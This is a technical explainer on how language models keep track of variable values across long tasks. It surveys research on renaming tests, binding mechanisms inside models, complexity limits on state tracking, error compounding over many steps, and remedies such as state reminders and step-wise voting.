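Renaming variables directly tests whether a model follows the definitions in the text or relies on what names usually mean. A tester can take a problem with `price`, `quantity` and `total` and replace the names with `zk`, `m` and `q7`, changing nothing else. A harder version swaps the original names, so that `quantity` holds the price. The correct answer stays the same in both versions.

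The closest counterpart to renaming variables in GSM-Symbolic is a condition that changes only proper names, such as those of people, foods and currencies. Accuracy on the original questions was near the middle of the range for the renamed versions, so this kind of change seems fairly harmless.

Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes a larger effect in code. Code models performed significantly worse when the ReCode benchmark renamed variables or reworded docstrings without changing their meaning. One model, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved a problem but failed it when the function had a different name.

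Yang also tested odd names in a game with ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opens one box and takes one key, and the model must then list all 20 states as true or false. A line in the familiar notation is `OPENED(BOX-3)=True`, while a line in the odd notation is something like `NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True`. Although the dissertation is recent, the experiments come from a 2023 paper and used the ChatGPT of that time.

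After five worked steps, ChatGPT got the whole list right 36% of the time with familiar names and 52% with odd ones. After two worked steps, the figures were 22% and 19%. Yang suggests that odd names may sometimes help a model avoid unhelpful learned patterns. But with 50 items per condition, even the 16-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Reversing the meaning of the words had a much clearer effect. When the instructions defined `True` as "not opened" or "not obtained", accuracy with familiar names and five worked steps fell from 36% to 2%, and a second kind of reversal reduced it to zero. In this condition, ChatGPT seems to have relied on the words' usual meanings rather than the stated ones.

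### Length, scoring, distractors and thinking

Adding steps makes a test harder, but it usually also makes the final state more complicated. Yang separated the two effects by starting some games from the state that the early steps would have produced. With familiar names and two worked steps, the share of fully correct lists rose from 22% to 46%, so much of the difficulty came from the number of steps. The share rose by at least 24 points in three of the four comparisons and by only 2 in the fourth.

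Yang traced much of the decline over successive steps to ChatGPT failing to retain earlier states and making updates that no step had called for. Both faults affect boxes and keys that the current step should have left unchanged. A test with questions only about the variable that just changed would miss these faults, so some questions should cover variables that have not changed recently.

The scoring rule can hide the same problem. In the condition where 22% of the lists were fully correct, 92% of the individual states were correct. But each step changes only 2 of the 20 states, so a model that copied the previous list unchanged would get 90% of the states right and none of the lists. It helps to report both scores, along with what copying would achieve.

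A second variable of the same type is a more useful distractor than an irrelevant remark. If a text gives the prices of two tickets, a model that confuses them makes a binding error, which is visible in its wrong answer. An irrelevant remark, such as one that some kiwis are small, instead tests whether the model ignores information it doesn't need. Running each item with and without the distractor shows how much the distractor lowers accuracy.

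Letting a model reason before it answers changes what the test measures, as the results for Llama 3 70B show, and leaving out the instruction to reason isn't enough to prevent it. Even without that instruction, GPT-4o wrote longer answers after more updates (the correlation between length and number of updates was 0.85, against 0.91 with the instruction). Its perfect scores in the "without" condition are therefore weak evidence of what it can do without intermediate text. Testing that requires limiting the answer to a single word or number, switching off any reasoning mode and checking the length of the output.

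A strict format can itself lower a model's score. Długosz and colleagues found that Meta-Llama-3-8B scored 55% on the original questions but only 16% with the "Given" list, and it left many answers empty. A tester who saw only the second score might conclude that the model can't do the mathematics.

A program can generate new test items with little effort. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and questions, so newer models may have trained on those too, and it is safer to generate new ones for each test. The new numbers should have about as many digits as the old ones, because otherwise the comparison measures arithmetic as well as memory.

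### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 familiar problems right and 84 of 100 fresh ones. The difference is 6 points. If the two sets are independent, its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives about −3 to +15 points. The result fits a serious drop, and it also fits no drop at all.

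With the same percentages, the interval would exclude zero only if each set had about 240 problems or more. Even then, the tester would miss a real 6-point drop about half the time, because the measured difference varies between samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the tester needs roughly 490 problems in each set.

Pairing each fresh problem with the familiar one it was reworked from can help a lot, because the tester can then count how many answers changed. If 6 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the interval for the drop in score is about +1 to +11 points, which excludes zero. If 12 got worse and 6 got better, the totals are still 90 and 84, but the interval is about −2 to +14.

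Extra versions of the same problem add less information than they seem to, as the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic showed, and so do repeated runs of one item. In the MD5 runs, the same skip from 40 to 48 kept recurring at the same place. It is better to use more templates. Each figure in the table of small worlds above is based on 50 sequences, so a score of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Fifty sequences are enough to tell GPT-4o from GPT-3.5, but not to rank the three weaker models.

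## How a model stores a variable's value, and how it loses it

Counting wrong answers only measures how often a model loses a value. To find out how this happens, researchers record the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes. So far they have done this mostly with small open models and short artificial texts.

Most LLMs are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates these vectors in a fixed number of *layers*. The vectors are the model's *activations*, and unlike its parameters, they depend on the text. Within a layer, components called attention heads compare the vector at one token with the vectors at earlier tokens and copy information from those that match.

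Information moves only from left to right, so in the line `x = 3`, the vector at x can't contain the value that comes after it. But the vector at 3 can contain information about the x, and the model needs that information to find the right number when it later has to give the value of x.

### Matching labels on a name and its value

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for this trace using short passages. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

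They proposed that the model adds a label to each name and the same label, in a slightly different form, to the matching country. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's. For the countries, this gives

activation at "France" = vector for France + country label 0

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country label 1

and the names have labels 0 and 1 of their own.

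If this is right, swapping the two country labels should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, even though the text is unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the effect of the particular words. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, still gave the answer that the text supports.

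| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. The second exchange restored the right answers because the labels matched again, whereas an intervention that only damaged the activations would do more harm when applied twice. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

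The labels also seem to be fairly general. In a test on texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from a different task, about coloured shapes. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% with labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. Labels from a task with longer attributes worked much less well (47%). The interventions were more reliable in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. Most of their texts had only two or three pairs.

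The same experiments suggest how a model could confuse two variables. When the researchers placed the two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. A model in this condition still has both values but has lost the information about which value belongs to which name. For example, it would sometimes use the adult price for a child's ticket, even though both prices are in the text.

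### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what distinguishes one label from the next. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. They analysed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction matched the order in which the text mentioned the boxes, with the first box at one end and the last at the other.

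To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues changed the activation at the letter Z in the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". Without a change, the model continued with "coffee". When they moved the activation one to six equal steps along the direction, the answers were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The answers moved down the list but repeated the map and skipped the coat. They explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so an equal step can stay within one range or skip the next.

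The direction follows the order in which the boxes are mentioned, not their position in the text. When the researchers put filler words before the list, every box moved to a later position but kept its place in the order, and the direction still matched the order. The match was slightly weaker, but still present, in texts where the objects and boxes were scattered around and no object was in a box. The direction therefore mainly encodes something like "third item mentioned", and only to a small extent that two things belong together.

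This fits Feng and Steinhardt's otherwise puzzling finding that altering the names' position information hardly changed the model's answers. Their intervention left the labels in place, and a label that means "second" doesn't depend on the token's position in the text.

Dai and colleagues changed activations only in the question, so their study doesn't explain how the model creates the order signal while it processes the list. But the basic result has held up. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on order as a common finding in language models.

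### Long lists

An order signal that works for seven boxes may not work for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with pairs of texts in which different ways of looking up a value lead to different answers. A short version looks like this:

- Original text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

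The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the model's run on the original text. If this activation encodes the second place in the list, the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it encodes a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

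All three answers occurred. When the list had 20 groups of items, position determined the answers of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers there were items near the indicated position, and items farther from it were less common.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula that gives each item *i* a score, where a higher score means a more likely answer:

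score(*i*) = position weight × bell curve around the indicated place + name weight (only if *i* has the indicated name) + pointer weight (only if *i* is the indicated word)

The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version of the formula that used only an exact position in the list scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely (0.50). The mixture appeared in all nine models tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't just a weakness of very small models.

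The place, name and pointer signals normally all indicate the same item, and the exact name and pointer signals make up for the blurred place signal. Errors should appear when the exact signals weaken. The name signal weakened when the researchers added filler sentences between the items. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the place signal also nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first item. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

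This mechanism is likely to make the model give the value of a neighbouring variable. A tester can check for this error by recording how many lines separate the value the model gave from the correct one. If most wrong answers come from one or two lines away, a blurred order signal is a plausible cause. An even spread over the list would suggest a different cause.

### A transformer trained on small programs

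Looking up a value takes more than one step when a variable refers to another variable. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on this task to see how the skill develops. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Each program had 17 lines. The first 16 each set a letter to a digit or to another letter, and the last was a query for the value of one letter. For example, a program might contain `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and end with a query for z. The answer was one to four assignments away. The researchers trained the model on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

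Accuracy rose in two jumps:

1. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. It got about 12% right, and guessing among ten digits gives 10%.
2. Between about 1,200 and 14,000 steps, it got 56% right, mostly by answering with the digit on the first or second line. This worked well because the program generator tended to put the start of a long chain near the top.
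3. From about 34,000 steps, accuracy reached 99%, and it later exceeded 99.9% for all chain lengths.

In the second stage, the model got more than half the answers right without following any chains, so a test score of 56% on such programs is not evidence that a model can follow references.

In the final model, attention heads passed the value down the chain. In the example, they copied the 8 to the b in `q = b`, then to the q in `z = q`, and finally to the z in the question. Copies to later links generally happened in later layers. The model seemed to track only the values it needed, not every variable.

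Wu and colleagues tested this account by making a second version of each program with a different starting digit, such as `b = 5`. They then copied the activation at a single token and layer from the run on the second version into the run on the first. If the output changed from 8 to 5, that activation was carrying the value. The activations that changed the output lay along the chain, in the expected order. In a narrower test, they exchanged only the small part of the activation that encodes numbers, and the output changed as predicted in 92% of cases. When they exchanged only the part that encodes variable names, it did so in 87%.

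This account does not fully explain programs with four assignments, where the researchers could not trace the signal past the second link, yet the model still answered correctly. Either something else must carry the value the rest of the way, or the value must be spread over several tokens so that changing one has no effect.

The shortcut from the second stage also never disappeared. When the answer was on the first line, the fully trained model still copied that digit almost directly to the end, and it used the longer route when the shortcut would have failed. This suggests one way outdated values could arise, since a variable's first value tends to be near the top of a text and any remaining preference for early lines would favour it. This model nearly always used the longer route when it needed to, but a general-purpose LLM has had far less training on any one kind of problem, so it may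 rely on a similar shortcut when it shouldn't.

Looking up values by name has a similar weakness. An outdated line such as `x = 3` still matches the name x, so the model needs another signal that a later line has replaced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't examine this case, because each item appeared only once in their lists. Outdated values made up about a quarter of the wrong answers in the earlier box test, which fits both explanations.

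### Shuffles of five objects

In the small programs, a chain of four links took up about half of the model's layers. A longer calculation may involve hundreds of changes, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. The standard example for studying this problem is a series of shuffles. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses five objects in the order A B C D E.

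Suppose the first shuffle swaps the objects in first and fourth place, which gives D B C A E. The second moves the object in third place to the end, which gives D B A E C. Applying the same two shuffles in the opposite order gives E B D A C instead. The order of the shuffles matters, so a model can't just count how often each one occurs.

It doesn't have to apply them one at a time, however. Two neighbouring shuffles can always be merged into a single shuffle with the same effect. With eight shuffles, a first round of merging leaves four, a second leaves two, and a third leaves one, which the model applies to A B C D E. All the merges in a round can happen at once, in the same layer. For *n* shuffles, the number of rounds is

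log₂ *n*, rounded up,

so a thousand shuffles need 10 rounds and a million need 20. This is a large saving, but the number still grows without limit, and a model with a fixed number of layers must eventually run out.

With only three objects, a method could avoid this growth by tracking whether the number of exchanges is even or odd and counting rotations in threes. A fixed number of layers can do both for a series of any length. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this kind of decomposition fails.

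Complexity theorists don't know whether an entirely different method would work for five objects. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a reasonable number of gates that can count. In the class NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length, as it does in the merging method. In 1986 David Barrington showed that shuffles of five objects are as hard as any problem in NC¹. A fixed-depth method for them would therefore prove that the two classes are equal. Most specialists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

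Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its parameters. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can track five objects through shuffle sequences of every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place these transformers inside TC⁰.

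Writing intermediate steps removes this obstacle. If the model writes D B C A E after the first shuffle and D B A E C after the second, each new line requires only one shuffle of the line above it. The model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, so computation grows with the length of the problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model can handle the shuffles, or any other system with a fixed, finite set of states, if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is small at best, and they found no specific problem for which it would help. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result for models that store their numbers with limited precision, which is closer to how real computers work.

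### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about what is possible for inputs of every length, so they don't give a length at which a particular model will fail. In principle, a model with dozens of layers could merge far more shuffles than any user is likely to ask for.

For their positive result, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. They didn't show that ordinary training would find those parameters, or that a real model would carry out each step correctly. If a model writes a wrong line, that line stays in the context, where later steps build on it and it may make further errors more likely (self-conditioning).

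Many everyday problems don't come near the limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking problems into four levels of difficulty. At the first level, values never change. At the second, each update writes a given value. At the third, variables interact in limited ways, and the fourth has no restrictions. A program that sets `x = 3` and later `x = 5` belongs to the second level, as do the light switches in the tests by Rezaee and colleagues. Their swaps among three people belong to the third, and only something like the five-object shuffles reaches the fourth.

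A fixed number of layers is therefore a poor explanation for most of the errors described so far. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after two swaps among three people. In theory, a transformer can track any number of such swaps, so the model must have failed for some other reason, such as not having learned a suitable method.

Experiments by Li and colleagues support this view. They trained small language models on a million series of 100 shuffles, with either three or five objects, to find out which method the models would learn. They then changed the first shuffle in a series and restored the original activations for part of the series, one layer at a time. The results matched the merging method. The stretch of text that a model had already incorporated roughly doubled from layer to layer, and the researchers found no sign that any model worked through the shuffles one by one.

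Some of the models first computed whether the total number of exchanges was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then used merging to choose among the rest. Models that used this shortcut generally did worse on long series. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and earlier training, and hardly at all on its size.

Accuracy was near perfect up to about the length the models had seen in training, then dropped steeply. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open research model with 12 layers. At one merge per layer, 12 layers are enough for 4,096 shuffles, but the models failed on far shorter sequences, so training seems to have set the limit rather than depth. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

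If a model runs out of layers while merging, the method predicts a particular error. After three rounds, the vector at the last shuffle holds the combined effect of the last eight shuffles. With ten shuffles, the first two would be missing, and the model would give the order that the last eight produce from A B C D E. A tester can add this answer to the list of predicted errors.

### Starting a calculation too early

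Intermediate text helps only if the steps come in a workable order. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio. Each quantity depends on others, and the solution has to define them one at a time. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

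The most common reasoning mistake was to start defining a quantity before calculating everything it depends on. In each line of a solution, the model names a quantity before calculating it. Once it has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it can't delete those words and has to continue with some value, even if an input is missing. Ye and colleagues credit the finding to their earlier study, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o made the same mistake.

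When a model names a quantity too early, its activations often contain information about the mistake, but only after it has written the name. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to predict whether a given quantity was ready to be calculated. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities. When the model had just named a quantity too early, the probe classified it as not ready in about 60% of cases.

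Ye and colleagues' explanation for this is that the model has to select among all the quantities in the problem before it writes a name. Afterwards it can process the inputs of just one quantity, which makes a missing input easier to detect. Accuracy improved when the researchers used the probe to trigger a retry from the end of the previous sentence. However, each retry is another random sample, so its success depends on chance.

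Teaching the model to correct its mistakes was harder than detecting them. It worked when the data included wrong steps followed by corrections from the start of training. Adding such data later, while adjusting only a small part of the parameters, didn't significantly improve the results. To create the wrong steps, inserting a random later step and then returning to the right one worked almost as well as carefully constructing realistic mistakes.

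A premature definition is a planning error under the rule of labelling the first wrong line, but it can look like a lost variable because the line contains a wrong value. A labeller can tell the two apart by listing each quantity's inputs and checking that the solution has a value for each input before it is needed. If a value is missing, the model skipped a step. If all the values are there but the line uses a different number, the model looked up the wrong value.

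## How to keep variables straight over many steps: model size, reasoning and outside tools

A model that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a three-step problem without an error about 97% of the time, but a 200-step problem only about 13% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly real models fail on long but easy tasks, and whether larger models or more reasoning help.

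### A running sum

Their task leaves the model almost nothing to work out. The context holds a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and then "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

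The dictionary is in the context, so the model needs no facts from its training. It also needs no plan, because the user picks every word. The model only has to carry out the steps, which Sinha and colleagues call *execution*.

A step can be right even if the total is wrong. Suppose the model replies 58 after "coach", which is wrong, and −6 after "doubt". The second reply correctly updates 58, so it counts towards *step accuracy*, the share of single steps that are correct given the state the model had reached. *Task accuracy*, which is stricter, is the share of runs without any mistake so far.

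Sinha and colleagues ran the task 100 times on each of seven open models, four sizes of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right, and the larger ones went clearly longer without a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

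The models were nearly perfect at each part of the task separately, looking up numbers and adding two given numbers, even over long runs. They made more mistakes when they had to add a given number to their own previous total, and even more when they also had to look the number up. The main difficulty seems to be keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

### The horizon formula

Let p be the step accuracy. If p is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of an error-free run of H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen level s gives the horizon length:

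p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up to a whole step

| Step accuracy | Horizon for a 50% chance of no error | Horizon for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 224 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it adds more than 6,000 steps to the horizon. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of feasible tasks grows fast.

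The formula also assumes that a model never corrects itself, so a single mistake ends the run. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their own data contradict the assumption that p is constant. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100% and became less accurate on individual turns as the runs went on. The formula will therefore tend to overestimate the horizon if step accuracy is measured on short tasks.

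### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline could have two causes. The context grows with every turn, and models tend to do worse on long contexts, whatever they contain. The model's earlier mistakes also stay in the context and could make new ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier replies with made-up ones. They set the share that were wrong and measured step accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy declined somewhat even then. It declined further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called *self-conditioning*.

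Model size helped with only one of the two causes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because LLMs are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

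Switching on thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Gemma3, which was only asked to reason step by step, still did worse after a history with errors. This second result is less certain because the researchers had to invent reasoning for each planted answer, which is hard to do without creating contradictions.

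They give two possible reasons why thinking helps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, may weaken its tendency to merely continue the text. Or the benefit may come from the software, which deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* is hard to reconcile with the second reason, since its MD5 runs collapsed without the model's earlier reasoning. Pasting the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help. Apparently the reasoning has to be in the separate channel where the model normally writes it. The right setting probably depends on the model, so both are worth testing.

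A single mistake can also ruin a run without causing any others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger with one record per turn and asked it, among other things, to count the records. After about 100 turns in each run, he raised the count in one of the model's own replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 20 turns later. Nearly all of those later steps were correct by the definition of step accuracy. Preventing self-conditioning wouldn't have repaired these runs, because the next step would still have started from the wrong value.

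### How far thinking extends a run

Sinha and colleagues also sent many words in a single turn and asked only for the final sum. They looked for the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time. No model that had to answer directly handled more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When allowed to think first, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

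Under the formula's assumptions, 432 steps at 80% correspond to a step accuracy of 99.95%, and 2,176 steps to 99.99%. A fivefold difference in horizon can thus come from a difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step. (The frontier models had only 20 to 50 runs each, so the exact numbers are rough.)

A model could in principle compute a running sum by adding the numbers in groups, without following the total from word to word. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. Without thinking, no model could multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking helped a great deal.

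Newer models have replaced all of these, and nobody seems to have published running-sum results for the leading models of 2026. Measurements from 2026 cover other tasks and mostly smaller models. In the MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls that depended on one another. It returned the right checksum in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer, or 62%. Another 71 runs with the same provider never reached an answer. Some of those were development runs that the researchers aborted, but if all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20%. The two rates correspond to an accuracy per step of about 99.8% and 99.2%.

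Serval compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking turned off, in runs of 400 records each. The 4-billion-parameter model lost count in 14 of 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion models in none, and the 32-billion model in 2. Counting is much easier than adding looked-up numbers, since the model only has to add one to the number in its last reply. That may be why Qwen3-8B made no counting error in 8,000 undisturbed steps but failed so early at the running sum. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still treats it as an open issue whether reliability over long runs scales at all.

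### Losing the place instead of the value

The running-sum results suggest that models are bad at updating a value. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports a different result for a model that had learned to update values. A Code World Model is an LLM trained on records of running Python programs, which list each executed line with the values of all variables at that point. To predict what a program returns, the model writes such a record itself, alternating between the next command and the resulting values.

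Rahmani tested it on programs that shuffle the values of five variables, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = b, e, a, c, d`. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, even though it writes out the values after every line, which should keep its fixed number of layers from being an obstacle.

Most failures began when the model wrote the wrong command. In a shorter example with three variables, the program's next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but the model wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`. This made the later values wrong, even if the model carried out each command perfectly.

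To confirm this, Rahmani inserted the right command at every step and let the model predict only the values. The final state was then correct in 90% of cases after 128 shuffles, or about 99.9% accuracy per step. The model could track the values but lost its place in the program. The skipped rounds in the MD5 runs were a similar failure.

The two experiments are compatible. In the running sum, the user supplies the next word in every turn, so the models couldn't lose their place, but they still failed. Unlike Rahmani's model, they had no special training in updating values. Each of their updates also required a lookup and an addition, while Rahmani's model only had to move values around.

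The type of error a model makes can depend on the task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi, where disks of different sizes move between three pegs, and for Checkers Jumping, where rows of red and blue pieces change places on a line. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly failed by choosing the wrong move. In Checkers Jumping, it mostly chose the right move but then wrote down the wrong board, typically leaving one red piece out of a long row of them. Pushkin and Abbé think numbering the pieces, as they did with the disks in Tower of Hanoi, might prevent this, but they didn't test it.

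Anyone diagnosing a long run should therefore record the command and the resulting values at each step. If the commands go wrong first, the model is losing its place, and software that gives it one line at a time may help. If the values go wrong first, the remedies below are more relevant.

### Writing out the full state

The most direct remedy is to put the current value of every variable next to the question, so the model doesn't have to pick it out from older values. The clearest measurement comes from Serval, who placed a block of irrelevant text before every record in one experiment. The count went wrong within 200 turns in 15 of 20 runs, but it never went wrong when a line with the true last count came between the irrelevant text and the record. A meaningless line of the same length didn't help (19 of 20 runs failed), so the benefit didn't come from the extra tokens. The wording "last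 valid counter" may have helped as well as the number.

The reminder added only about 16 tokens to more than 6,600, but it had to be frequent. When Serval gave it only once, right after the first mistake, the count recovered for at least five turns in 8 of 15 runs, and in 4 of those 8 it later went wrong again. He didn't test any frequency between once and every turn.

The reminder was always right because an outside program did the counting, and if software can keep the count, the model doesn't have to. The remedy still makes sense for mixed work, such as a conversation in which a program tracks a customer's balance and the model handles the language. Having the model write out its own state gives less protection against errors, since the model would copy a wrong value into the next summary, as it did with the planted count.

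Full records also get long. In Rahmani's tests, the model had 8,000 tokens to simulate each program. One test used HumanEval, a set of programming problems from the 2021 Codex paper, and asked the model what finished programs return. The model gave a wrong answer in 4.5% of cases and ran out of tokens in another 4.1%. Loops were a common cause of running out, because each pass adds several lines to the record.

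A full record also doesn't help much if the model misreads the values. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs on another benchmark, CruxEval-O, but 73% of the wrong ones. Rahmani blames the way text is divided into tokens. The two characters `-.` are a single token on their own, but that token doesn't occur in `a-.-.b`, so a model that has to split the text at `-.` may not find it. When he nested five string functions, the model was right only 25% of the time. With five nested functions on numbers, lists or other types, it made no mistakes, though there were only ten examples of each type.

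Adding other helpful text can cause new errors. Serval's model also had to report whether it had seen a record's code before. Listing all earlier codes before each record cut its errors on this question to about a quarter, but the count then went wrong in all 20 runs. Repeating the instructions before each record disrupted the count in 6 of 8 runs. Serval can't say whether the content of the inserted text or its mere presence caused the problem. Either way, anyone who adds a memory or search system to help a model with one kind of information should check that the model still handles the other kinds correctly.

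### Removing wrong steps from the context

If a model's old mistakes cause new ones, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested the simplest way of doing this on Gemma3-12B, keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate.

A short window works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. If a later step needs a value from 50 turns ago, the window will have deleted it. The window lowers the rate of new mistakes but doesn't repair old ones, because it keeps the latest total even when that total is wrong.

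Deleting only the wrong steps would avoid the first problem, but they have to be found first. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as judges of *agents*, systems in which an LLM works on a task by choosing and using tools. On the longest quarter of the runs, the judges' ability to find the first error dropped more than their ability to rate single steps. Self-conditioning also does the most damage in long runs, so wrong steps are hardest to find where deleting them would help most.

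Going back to an earlier state also has limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' state from just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the system would have followed again after the reset. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on it. An LLM did the labelling, and few of the faults were lost variables in the narrow sense, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

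### Splitting the work and voting

A more radical way to keep old mistakes out of the model's input is to give each step to a fresh call, which receives only the instructions and the current state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combines this with voting. For each step, the system samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. It also discards replies whose form suggests an error, such as a broken output format.

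Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is then

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 0.729 / 0.730, or 99.9%. For very long tasks, raising the required lead by one vote can greatly improve the chance of success. Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. At a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of getting every move right is about 34% with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four.

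Meyerson and colleagues' system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million steps without an error, using fairly small models that did not reason before answering. The result is impressive, but the puzzle suits the method because its fixed strategy reduces the work to small, separate steps, none of them especially hard.

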